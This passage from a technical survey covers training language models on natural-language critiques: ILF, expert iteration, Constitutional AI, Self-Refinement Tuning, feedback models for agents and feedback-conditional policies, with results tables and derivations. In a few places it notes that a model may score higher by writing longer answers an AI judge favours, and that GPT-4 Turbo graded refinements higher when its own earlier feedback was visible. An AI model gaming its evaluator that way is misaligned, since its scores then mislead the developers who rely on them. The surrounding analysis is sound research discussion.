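$$\log P(\text{good}\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

Expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method, raises the right-hand side by improving $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ in turn. In ILF, the critique and refinement improve $q$, and fine-tuning improves $\pi_\theta$. The policy should imitate the refinement procedure's distribution, reweighted towards high scores. This target has the same form as the RLHF solution $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, with the refinement procedure in place of the reference policy. The derivation needs no constancy assumption, because $q_x$ is now part of the target.

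Scheurer and colleagues connect this to a 2022 result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, who showed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to variational inference, which approximates the distribution a model should have after updating on evidence about reward. Imitating refinements and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can therefore both be described as updating a prior model on evidence of quality.

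This link is weaker than it may appear. The two methods start from different priors, and one uses a reward model's score as evidence while the other uses a yes/no judgement about a comment. They also fit the target differently, since fine-tuning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalizes a policy for missing answers that the target contains, while the RLHF objective amounts to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalizes it for giving answers that the target lacks. This last difference disappears only if the policy can match its target exactly.

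Expectation-maximization guarantees that $\log P(\text{good}\mid x)$ itself never falls only if each round sets $q$ to the exact updated distribution. ILF uses refinements instead, which can be expected to improve on the drafts if the critiques are informative and the model can use them. These conditions don't follow from the Bayesian interpretation, so they have to be tested experimentally.

### Removing words on request

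The team began with a task simple enough to mark automatically. Each sentence contained up to ten insults along with the words "nice person". The model had to follow feedback to remove one, two or three particular insults and change nothing else. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

| Model | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (size undisclosed; about 350 million parameters by an outside estimate) | 1.2% | 1.6% |
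| Babbage (about 1 billion) | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Curie (about 6.7 billion) | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Davinci (about 175 billion) | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Only the largest models succeeded fairly often, and even they failed on more than 60% of the sentences. Instruction tuning made little difference. The team used 175-billion-parameter models for all its work on summaries.

### Does the critique improve the rewrite?

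A model asked to improve a summary may do so even without a critique. To test this, the 2023 study had human evaluators compare several kinds of rewrite with the original drafts. It also asked crowd workers whether each rewrite addressed the main point in the critique.

| Summary | Preferred to the draft | Fixes the critic's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
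| Rewrite with the critique, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewrite with the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Summary written by an annotator | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The best rewrites gained 19.1 points over an even split of 50%. Asking for a better summary accounts for 9.4 of those points, adding the critique for 4.5, and selecting among the rewrites for 5.2. The critique had a much clearer effect on whether the rewrite fixed the fault. But the chosen rewrites still missed the critic's main point more than 40% of the time, which suggests that many of the texts ILF trains on lack the correction the critic asked for.

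The critique mattered more in the 2022 study. Evaluators preferred rewrites made without feedback to the original drafts 50.3% of the time, and rewrites made with feedback 60.5% of the time. The authors wrote those critiques, following instructions to say how the summary could improve, while the 31 crowd workers in the 2023 study could criticise as they liked.

The selection step was weak. On a separate set of 200 posts, the refinement picked by the yes/no question beat a randomly picked one 56.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a reward model trained on 5,000 votes and 65.0% for picking the longest refinement. Length was probably a stand-in for content, since 77% of the critiques in the training data pointed out missing information and every summary had to fit into 48 tokens. The team labeled length a heuristic specific to this task. They recommended the averaged yes/no question because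 it performed well and depended less on any one wording.

### Five thousand critiques of Reddit summaries

For the main experiment evaluators ranked summaries of 698 new posts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's summary beat one written by an annotator, with ties counting as half. The annotators' summaries set a high standard, since evaluators preferred them 72% of the time to the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The study held two separate evaluations, with standard errors between 1.6 and 1.9 points:

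| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, the model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best-of-64 from the instruction-tuned model | above all fine-tuned models | 45.1% |
| Best-of-64 from the ILF model | – | 50.8% |

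Figures from different columns are not comparable. The same ILF summaries scored 31.3% in one evaluation and 36.0% in the other because the evaluators compared them with different alternatives and human rankings are noisy.

More than half of the rise from 22.5% to 31.3% with ILF has nothing to do with critiques, because fine-tuning GPT-3 on the uncorrected drafts already brought it to 27.3%. The refinements added 4 points, and some of that may come from rewriting itself, since rewrites made without a critique also beat the drafts. The team did not fine-tune a model on rewrites made without critiques, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of critiques from the effect of rewriting.

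ILF's lead over fine-tuning on annotators' summaries is also uncertain. It was 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second, with a standard error of nearly 2 points on each figure. It is more surprising that ILF did as well as it did, since the annotators' summaries were much better than the refinements. This is probably because text written by a similar model is easier for a model to imitate. GPT-3 gave the refinements a higher probability than the annotators' summaries even before training, and after training it predicted new refinements better than new human summaries. The training settings did not favour ILF either, because the team tuned the learning rate and the number of passes on the human summaries and reused those values for the refinements.

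Annotators spent an average of 182.5 seconds writing a critique, only 7% less than the 195.5 seconds they spent writing a complete summary. A vote took 61.5 seconds. At those rates, 5,000 critiques take about 250 hours and 5,000 votes about 85. Best-of-64 with a reward model trained on the votes also beat ILF by 9 points in the second evaluation, but it has to generate and score 64 summaries for each one it delivers, while the ILF model generates one.

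Combining the two reached 50.8%, level with the annotators. Scheurer and colleagues take this as a sign that a model learns different things from critiques than from votes. They may be right, but the ILF model differs from the instruction-tuned model in more than the critiques, and fine-tuning on uncorrected drafts alone had already produced a better summarizer than the instruction-tuned model. The natural control would have been best-of-64 sampling from a model fine-tuned on drafts.

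Training a model to write its own critiques did not help. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to read a post and a draft, then write a critique followed by a refinement. This model's win rate was 26.1% in the second evaluation, almost 10 points below plain ILF. The team attributes this to the task being harder and thinks more data or better settings could change the result.

These studies tested GPT-3-generation models, which used critiques far less reliably than later models. The reward-based baseline was best-of-N sampling with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. None of the studies trained a policy by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how ILF compares with RLHF as developers practise it.

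### How far the model moved

Earlier research had linked a large KL divergence from the starting model to over-optimization of reward models, so Scheurer and colleagues measured how far each kind of fine-tuning moved GPT-3. They sampled 2,000 texts of 64 tokens and compared the probabilities the fine-tuned and original models gave them. The second column below uses samples from the fine-tuned model, and the third uses samples from the original.

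| Training data | KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), nats | KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' summaries | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Uncorrected drafts | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Refinements (ILF) | 1.10 | 0.60 |

ILF moved the model furthest. The paper's discussion ranks the annotators' summaries second, but its table ranks them last. The team had expected refinements to move the model less than human writing, to which GPT-3 initially assigned a lower probability. The paper suggests that the larger shift may partly explain ILF's larger gain. The table doesn't fit that explanation well, because the annotators' summaries moved the model least and still produced a better summarizer than the drafts did.

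The measurement is rough. The team sampled the texts without giving the model a post, so the figures measure a change in free-running text and are weak evidence about summaries. They also can't safely be compared with best-of-64's KL divergence of 3.17 nats to conclude that ILF changes the model less. The best-of-64 figure comes from a formula and measures the distance from the instruction-tuned model, whereas the ILF figure measures the distance from the original GPT-3. A later section discusses whether a small shift would make ILF safer.

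### One hundred critiques were not enough

The 2022 study reported that 100 critiques brought GPT-3's summaries to roughly human level. Evaluators preferred them to human-written summaries 51.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on uncorrected drafts and 35.0% for the instruction-tuned model. The standard errors were about 5 percentage points because the test had only 100 posts.

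The larger study did not reproduce this result. With 100 critiques, ILF had a win rate of 19.6%, the same as fine-tuning on drafts and lower than the instruction-tuned model. The ranking of the methods therefore changed between the two studies. Only the ranking can be compared, not the win rates themselves, because the human summaries in the earlier study came from Reddit users and were much easier to beat.

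Several differences could explain the change. In 2022 the authors both wrote the critiques and evaluated the results. They chose among 20 refinements by embedding similarity, a numerical measure of how close each refinement was in meaning to the critique. This works when the critique describes the ideal summary, as the authors' critiques often did. On the crowd workers' more varied comments, the method did no better than chance, with a 48.3% win rate against random selection. A developer who collects ordinary people's comments should expect results closer to those of 2023, when ILF needed more than 100 critiques to show any benefit over training on the drafts.

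### Repairing Python programs

Unit tests can check refinements of code, so the doubtful yes/no question is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 short tasks for beginners. They sampled 30 programs per task and kept the tasks on which all 30 failed. For each remaining task, an annotator picked a faulty program that looked easy to fix, explained in one to four sentences what was wrong and how to correct it, and then wrote a repair. The explanation could not include whole lines of code, so it was a critique rather than a solution. A critique with its repair took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

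CodeGen could hardly use the critiques at first. Given one worked example in the prompt, it repaired programs in 2.0% of single attempts. The rate fell to 0.4% when the critique was about a different program, so the model was making some use of the critiques' content. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeGen on 44 critiques paired with human-written repairs. On 128 other tasks, this refinement model succeeded in 19% of single attempts and solved 61% of the tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Its success rate fell as the critiques covered more bugs. Taking one correct repair for each solved task gave 78 training examples for the final model.

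The evaluation used 100 further tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Training data for CodeGen | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the refinement model (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and repairs, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
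| InstructGPT's critiques and repairs, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points over CodeGen without fine-tuning. The 2024 version by Chen and colleagues leads with a rise from 22% to 36%, where 22% is the score of the model trained on MBPP's solutions. That training had lowered CodeGen's pass@1, possibly because the model assigns low probability to the style of those solutions. The repairs are closer to what CodeGen would write anyway, and the same explanation is consistent with the Reddit results.

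In the more demanding comparison, with human repairs, ILF led by 3 points on 100 tasks, a margin too small to settle which is better. ILF also had an advantage, because its refinement model had learned from human repairs on 44 additional tasks that the rival model was not trained on. The result shows that a few dozen demonstrations of how to act on a critique allowed a model to produce further training data about as good as an expert's, but it does not show that critiques can replace demonstrations in code. The journal version adds that prompting a stronger model can often replace these demonstrations, though the policy may then be learning the stronger model's programming skill along with the content of the critique.

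Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques, 44 for the refinement model and 78 that led to a correct repair. The annotators also wrote critiques for the 50 tasks that the refinement model never solved. A developer would have to pay for those too, so the full count is 172, which is still small.

Critiques by people led to better models than critiques by InstructGPT (here text-davinci-002). In a sample of 50 critiques from each source, the human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Of InstructGPT's critiques, 14% identified no error in a program that had failed its tests, and another 8% were irrelevant. None of the human critiques had either fault. Having InstructGPT critique programs for up to 200 tasks brought modest gains but did not close the gap.

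This experiment changed two things at once, because InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the repairs. Its repairs were often correct even when its critique was wrong, so the critique was sometimes irrelevant to the outcome. The 11-point gap between human and model feedback therefore does not isolate the effect of a better critique. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

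### Smaller models can learn to use critiques

The code study qualifies the word-removal test's suggestion that only very large models can act on feedback. CodeGen is about the size of Curie, which failed over 90% of the word-removal sentences, but fine-tuning on 44 examples raised CodeGen's success at repairing programs from 2% to 19%. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks are different and the word-removal test measured what models could do when prompted, while fine-tuning can teach a skill that prompting doesn't bring out.

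In a later experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters also learned from its own rewrites. 175 billion parameters is therefore not a general threshold, although size still affects how well a model understands a difficult comment.

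## Repeating the cycle: expert iteration with critiques

After one round of ILF, the model may mention the lease but still write that the dog is staying for a month. In a second round, the critic reads a new draft. The wrong length of stay is now the worst fault, so the critic points it out and the next refinement can correct it. Repeating the cycle like this is a form of expert iteration, a method that Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for a board game in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017).

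The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the apprentice, picks a move immediately. The expert is a tree search, which explores thousands of possible continuations before it picks one, so it is much slower but stronger. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
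2. The expert searches each position and records its choice of move.
3. Supervised learning trains a new apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The researchers use the new apprentice to steer the search towards promising moves, which makes a stronger expert for the next iteration.

The last step distinguishes expert iteration from ordinary imitation, where the teacher never improves. In Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentices that did no searching outperformed the experts of earlier iterations.

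### What takes the place of search

In a language model, the slow procedure can be anything that turns the policy's output into better answers. ILF uses critique and refinement, while STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) rely on checking the final answer, without critiques.

| Part of the cycle | Hex | ILF | STaR and ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | Network that picks a move | Model that answers from the prompt alone | Model that answers from the prompt alone |
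| Slow expert | Tree search | Draft, critique, several refinements, selection | Repeated attempts, then a correctness check |
| Source of the improvement | Simulated play under exact rules | The critic's comment and the choice among refinements | Removal of wrong answers |
| How a better policy helps the expert | It directs the search | It writes better drafts, and better refinements if the same model refines | It gets more hard problems right |

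STaR has a model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, keeps the attempts that reach the known answer, fine-tunes on them and repeats. If the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the correct answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. ReST-EM samples many solutions per problem and keeps those that pass a correctness check. Filtering can only select from answers the model already produces. A critic who has read the post can supply a detail, such as the lease, that every sampled summary leaves out.

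Search in Hex also has an advantage over critique because the rules of the game determine who wins each simulated game, so more search usually leads to better moves. Nothing comparable guarantees that a rewritten summary is better than the draft. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that prompting a model to refine its own output does not reliably improve it, and that successes often depended on outside information about what the error was and where it occurred.

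### When another round helps

Anthony and colleagues identify two quantities that control how fast their method learns. One is the gap in performance between the apprentice and the improved expert, which limits how much a round can gain. The other is how closely the new apprentice matches the expert after training. With critiques in place of search, a round therefore helps under three conditions:

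- **Refinements beat drafts on average.** A model that rewrites every answer will spoil some good ones, and the repairs have to outweigh this damage.
- **Selection tracks quality.** Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, had GPT-4 Turbo grade refinements and found that it sometimes gave higher marks when its earlier feedback was in view, whatever the quality of the refinement. They therefore graded drafts and refinements separately.
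- **The policy can imitate the result.** As the previous section described, training on correct official solutions lowered CodeGen's success rate in single attempts.

An invented example shows how the gain shrinks. Suppose 60 of every 100 drafts contain a fault the critic can recognize, and refinement repairs half of these. The critic also objects to some sound drafts, and refinement introduces a fault into 5% of them. After fine-tuning, the policy's new drafts retain 80% of the net improvement.

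| Round | Faulty drafts per 100 | Repaired | Sound drafts spoiled | Reduction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The gain shrinks by 44% each round, because fewer drafts have faults for the critic to find and more are sound drafts that its critiques can make worse. Progress stops at about 9 faulty drafts per 100, where each round spoils as many drafts as it repairs. The table leaves out faults the critic can't recognize, which no number of rounds will remove.

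Leaving good drafts alone would lower that floor. *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* (2024) first trains a reviser to improve weak answers and preserve strong ones, then fine-tunes the policy on the reviser's output.

### The same step as reinforcement learning

In its simplest form, expert iteration takes the same training step as reinforcement learning. Suppose a model samples $N$ answers to a prompt and a checker gives each a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

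$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The rejected answers drop out of the sum because their reward is zero. What remains is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the $K$ accepted answers, except that fine-tuning divides by $K$ instead of $N$, which for one prompt changes only the size of the step. Fine-tuning on accepted samples is therefore a policy-gradient step with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. A baseline is a number subtracted from every reward, such as the group average in GRPO.

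Across many prompts, the choice of divisor also affects the direction. If developers keep one accepted answer per prompt, they follow the gradient of $\log P(\text{accepted}\mid x)$, which gives extra weight to prompts the model rarely gets right.

The missing baseline matters most in small samples. Fine-tuning gives each accepted answer a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while GRPO also makes failed answers less probable when others in their group pass. Averaged over many groups of eight, the plain form of GRPO updates the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, with a step seven-eighths as large, but in a single group the steps can differ considerably. For example, if all eight answers pass, fine-tuning still raises the probability of each, while GRPO makes no change.

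The two methods also differ in how often they collect new samples. Expert iteration usually takes many training steps on one batch of answers, while reinforcement learning typically samples again after a few. The equivalence holds exactly only at the weights that produced the answers, and the later steps of expert iteration use answers from older weights. Shortening the rounds of expert iteration gradually turns it into reinforcement learning.

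This equivalence no longer holds with critiques, because the accepted answer comes from a refinement model that was given the comment. To recover the policy gradient, a developer would have to multiply each answer's contribution by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is the probability that the refinement procedure produces it. If the policy is a thousand times less likely than the refinement procedure to write the answer, the correct weight is 0.001. ILF uses a weight of 1, so it can teach the policy answers it would almost never have sampled. A comment may lead to a usable training target even when every draft fails and GRPO gets no learning signal. However, a gradient step towards the refinement procedure's answers is no longer guaranteed to raise expected reward, even when every answer is correct.

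Anthony and colleagues found that expert iteration produced stronger Hex players than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, for the same number of network evaluations. This is weak evidence about language models, since an expert that relies on critiques has no exact rules to simulate. A fair comparison between ILF and GRPO would have to count the compute ILF uses for the draft, the critique, every refinement and the selection, as well as for training.

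### Repeated selection narrows the answers

Keeping only the best answer can remove variety quickly. Suppose a model writes summaries in two styles equally often, and one style always scores slightly higher. If the model samples five summaries and keeps the best, it keeps one in the lower-scoring style only when all five are in that style, which happens 1 time in 32. A model that imitated the selected summaries perfectly would use that style about 3% of the time after one round and about once in 34 million summaries after two.

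A pass/fail filter that accepts both styles would on average leave them equally common, but rare answers can still disappear by chance. If 1% of a model's acceptable answers are of an unusual kind, 37% of batches of 100 accepted answers will contain none of that kind.

The Hex experiments suggest that training on more of the expert's information produces a stronger policy. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move the search chose and another on how often the search explored each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. The ILF equivalent, which its derivation allows, would be to train on several refinements weighted by score instead of only the best one.

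### Several rounds of ILF

Scheurer and colleagues tested ILF on Reddit summaries with two and with three rounds, using 100 critiques per round. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 refinements, had the new model summarize 100 more posts, collected critiques of those summaries, and fine-tuned again on the resulting refinements. They fine-tuned the comparison models on the same total number of refinements, all from the first round.

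Human evaluators compared the summaries, with a standard error of 1.9 points on each win rate:

| Repeated-round model | Comparison model | 200 refinements | 300 refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned round after round | Fine-tuned in two steps on first-round refinements | 53.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned round after round | Fine-tuned once on first-round refinements | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Original GPT-3 fine-tuned on all rounds together | Fine-tuned once on first-round refinements | 48.9% | 55.6% |

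Only the last figure is clearly above 50%. The team suggests that a model fine-tuned round after round may forget what it learned earlier, while one trained on all the refinements together does not. That would explain the result with 300 refinements, but the team could not explain why training on them together didn't help with 200. It also notes that differences between the models in training settings and amount of data may have affected the results.

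Experiments on the board game Hex give some support for pooling the data. Anthony and colleagues got better results by adding to their dataset at every iteration than by replacing it, and keeping all the data appeared slightly better than keeping only the most recent. But the pooled ILF result is not quite a test of that procedure, because the drafts for later rounds came from the models fine-tuned one round at a time.

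Repetition was also unlikely to help in this experiment. The second round started from weaker drafts than the first, because 100 critiques had been too few for ILF to match the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model also wrote the second-round refinements, as it had in the first round, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 had not learned to follow instructions. Better drafts could have improved the expert, but the model that rewrote them stayed the same. In Hex, by contrast, each new network made the search stronger.

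### Model-written critiques

Repeating the cycle is expensive because human critics have to read new drafts every round. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces them with the model itself. In the supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts about harmful subjects. The model then criticizes each answer according to a principle from a written list, the constitution, and uses the criticism to revise the answer. The stage ends with supervised fine-tuning on the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues describe this as ILF with critiques written by a language model.

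The outside guidance consists of the principles and a few worked examples, so nobody has to comment on individual answers. The setting also suits a first round of critique, because an assistant trained only to be helpful is likely to produce many drafts with obvious faults. The method then switches to rewards. The fine-tuned assistant writes pairs of answers, a model judges which answer in each pair follows the principles better, and those judgements are used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

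Hu and colleagues used critiques for longer in Self-Refinement Tuning. In the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 answered 25,000 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo listed each answer's weaknesses, suggested improvements, scored it out of 10 and wrote a better version. After filtering, about 22,000 examples remained. The team then fine-tuned three sizes of Tulu 2 to produce the draft, critique and refinement in sequence, whereas ILF trains only on the refinement.

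In the second stage each fine-tuned model criticized and refined its own answers to new instructions. The team kept the pairs in which the model had given its refinement the higher mark, about 63,000 in all, and trained on them with DPO, treating the refinement as the preferred answer. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, question answering and general instructions:

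| Model size | Tulu 2 | After GPT-4 Turbo's critiques | After its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50.7 | 54.4 | 53.4 |
| 13 billion | 56.9 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| 70 billion | 70.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 |

The second stage added much less than the first, and it made the smallest model worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model's ability limits what it can learn from its own feedback. But both the critic and the training method changed between the stages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a second round.

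Scheurer and colleagues tried to train GPT-3 to write its own critiques and failed, but the first stage of Self-Refinement Tuning succeeded. It used over four times as many critiques, written by a stronger critic, which may explain the difference.

These scores do not show how much the first drafts improved, because the trained models refined each answer once before the evaluation. Refinement takes extra computation and is a different skill from answering well at the first attempt. GPT-4 models also judged the tests of general instructions, so a Tulu model may have gained partly by learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. On the harder version of those tests, the largest model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.6% to 25.8% over the two stages, but its answers became 73% longer. The 13-billion-parameter model provides better evidence for the second stage, since its win rate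 rose from 12.6% to 15.9% while its answers became slightly shorter.

Hu and colleagues also tested repeated refinement of the same answers, without training in between. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4 Turbo's average mark rose from 5.42 for the drafts to 6.93 after one refinement and 7.04 after two, then fell to 6.91 after three and 6.85 after four. The first refinement produced nearly all the improvement that this critic could detect. Fine-tuning between refinements might still help by improving answers to new prompts, but it can't train the critic to detect faults it has been missing.

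### Learning which actions to imitate

A critic can also help by choosing which of the policy's own actions to imitate, without rewriting them. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, did this for agents that follow written instructions in three simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and Touchdown (street navigation). The policy was a 770-million-parameter language model first trained on demonstrations.

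The team turned the agent's observations into text and gave GPT-4 up to 20 steps at a time. GPT-4 listed the steps that had helped with the task. A second small model, the language feedback model, learned to predict these judgements, so the team no longer needed GPT-4. In each round, the policy acted and the feedback model labelled every action as productive or not. The team then fine-tuned the policy on the productive actions, the demonstrations and the data from earlier rounds.

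Despite its name, the language feedback model gives the policy only one bit per action, which marks the action as productive or not. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that explained its judgements, and it identified productive actions about as accurately. People could use the explanations to check the training data, but the policy was never trained on them. The method is therefore close to STaR, except that it filters single actions instead of whole attempts and so identifies which actions were productive.

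Task completion rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting without training | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Policy trained on demonstrations | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Demonstrations plus actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations plus actions the feedback model approved | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| One round of adaptation to the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
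| Two rounds of adaptation | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

GPT-4 almost never completed these tasks itself, but its judgements improved the policy in all three environments. Imitating GPT-4's actions made the policy worse in two of them, although GPT-4 was allowed the same amount of output for both purposes. Judging an action was apparently easier than choosing one, especially in ScienceWorld, where the agent had about 1,900 plausible actions at each step.

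The paper reports that one round of adaptation gained 3.5 to 12.0 points over the policy trained on demonstrations, and 2.2 to 10.5 points over the policy that had already learned from approved actions. The agents practised in the same environments where they were later tested, though without demonstrations or further help from GPT-4. A second round added 0.7 to 1.9 points. These second-round gains are similar in size to the standard deviation across three training runs (1.0 to 1.3 points), but they are consistent with diminishing returns.

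Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, keep more of the text in a single pass over recorded data. They train a model to describe actions in terms of progress, quality and needed corrections, then freeze it. The policy incurs a loss when its action makes the description of the expert's action less probable. Their method outperformed the imitation and reinforcement learning baselines on control tasks such as parking a car and inserting a peg. A program assembled the descriptions from prepared phrases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would handle free-form criticism.

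Repeated imitation depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found that 0% to 22% of the steps GPT-4 labelled as productive were not, depending on the environment. For the weaker Llama 2 70B, the range was 52% to 68%, and the model often labelled irrelevant actions, such as opening and closing cabinets, as productive. When the team trained on Llama 2's judgements instead, completion rates fell to 56.0% in ALFWorld and 56.5% in Touchdown, below those of the policy that had only imitated demonstrations.

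## Models conditioned on the feedback they should receive

A feedback-conditional policy trains on the comments that ILF discards before fine-tuning and on the failed answers that filtering methods discard. Each training example consists of a comment, a prompt and the answer that received the comment, in that order, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the answer from the comment and prompt. At test time, the user writes the comment they would like the answer to receive.

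In the dog example, the training data might include these two texts, each placed around its post:

- "Leaves out the lease." [post] "My sister is moving house and wants me to keep her dog for a month."
- "Accurate and complete." [post] "I promised to keep my sister's dog for a week, but my lease forbids pets."

The model is trained to produce each summary after seeing the feedback that summary received. It learns to produce faulty summaries when the feedback is a complaint, so the training data can include bad answers without making them the default. A user can then put "Accurate and complete" before a new post to ask for a summary that fits that description.

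The comment here labels the answer rather than giving advice. "Leaves out the lease" shows the model what kind of summary draws that complaint, but doesn't lead it to add the lease. The model has to learn that obstacles matter by comparing such summaries with praised ones. Tayal and colleagues describe the training data for this family of methods as a prompt, a critique of a first answer and a revised answer, which would train a refinement model. In the two feedback-conditioned methods they cite, however, the comment is about the same answer the model learns to produce.

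### From "good" and "bad" to free text

Reinforcement learning researchers had already trained policies to choose actions that would earn a specified reward. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) replaced the numerical reward with words. They joined answers that people had ranked into one text, with "Bad" before the worse answer and "Good" before the better one. The model learned to predict the answers but not the labels, and at test time they prompted it with "Good". The two answers were often similar, so they randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens to keep the model from learning to copy the first answer into the second.

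Labellers preferred this model's Reddit summaries to those of a model trained by RLHF in 45.3% of comparisons and preferred the RLHF model's in 30.8%. In dialogue, they preferred this model in 36.9% of comparisons and the RLHF model in 23.4%. The remaining comparisons in both tasks were ties. However, small models trained this way did slightly worse than small models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

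These results provide little evidence about critiques, because templates turned the rankings into sentences without adding any information. When labellers compared versions of the model trained with and without the more descriptive phrases, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties, 15.1% favoured the phrases and 10.6% favoured the plain labels.

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) added a loop, in a method they call ALT. They sample answers, attach feedback and train the model, then ask the new model for answers that would earn the best feedback and repeat the process. Luo, Liu and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, introduced the term "feedback-conditional policy" and derived the distribution that such a policy should learn.

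### What asking for praise does to the probabilities

Suppose a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes the answers and a critic $\mathcal{M}$ comments on them. Among answers that drew the comment $c$, the share of each answer $y$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\mathcal{M}(c\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\mathcal{M}(c\mid x,y')}.$$

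A perfectly trained model would reproduce this distribution. With three possible summaries and "Accurate and complete" as the requested comment, the calculation might run as follows:

| Summary | Reference probability | Chance of praise | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the lease | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.27 |
| Mentions the lease, says a month | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.38 |
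| Mentions the lease, says a week | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.35 |

The products add up to 0.13, the chance that a summary from the reference policy earns praise. Under the new policy that chance is 0.40. The best summary is now seven times as likely as before, but the second one is still slightly more likely because it started out five times as likely as the best.

A developer could get exactly the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference policy until the critic praises an answer. That would take about eight attempts on average, while the trained model needs only one attempt and does not use a critic.

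The size of the change depends on how strict the critic is, and asking for praise has little effect when the critic praises nearly everything. If the three summaries had earned praise with probabilities 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, their new probabilities would be 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06, almost the same as the old ones.

### The reward hidden in the formula

Despite the title of their paper, Luo and colleagues show that the formula solves a reward problem. Let $c^+$ be the requested praise, take its log-probability as the reward, and set the coefficient $\beta$ of the KL penalty to 1:

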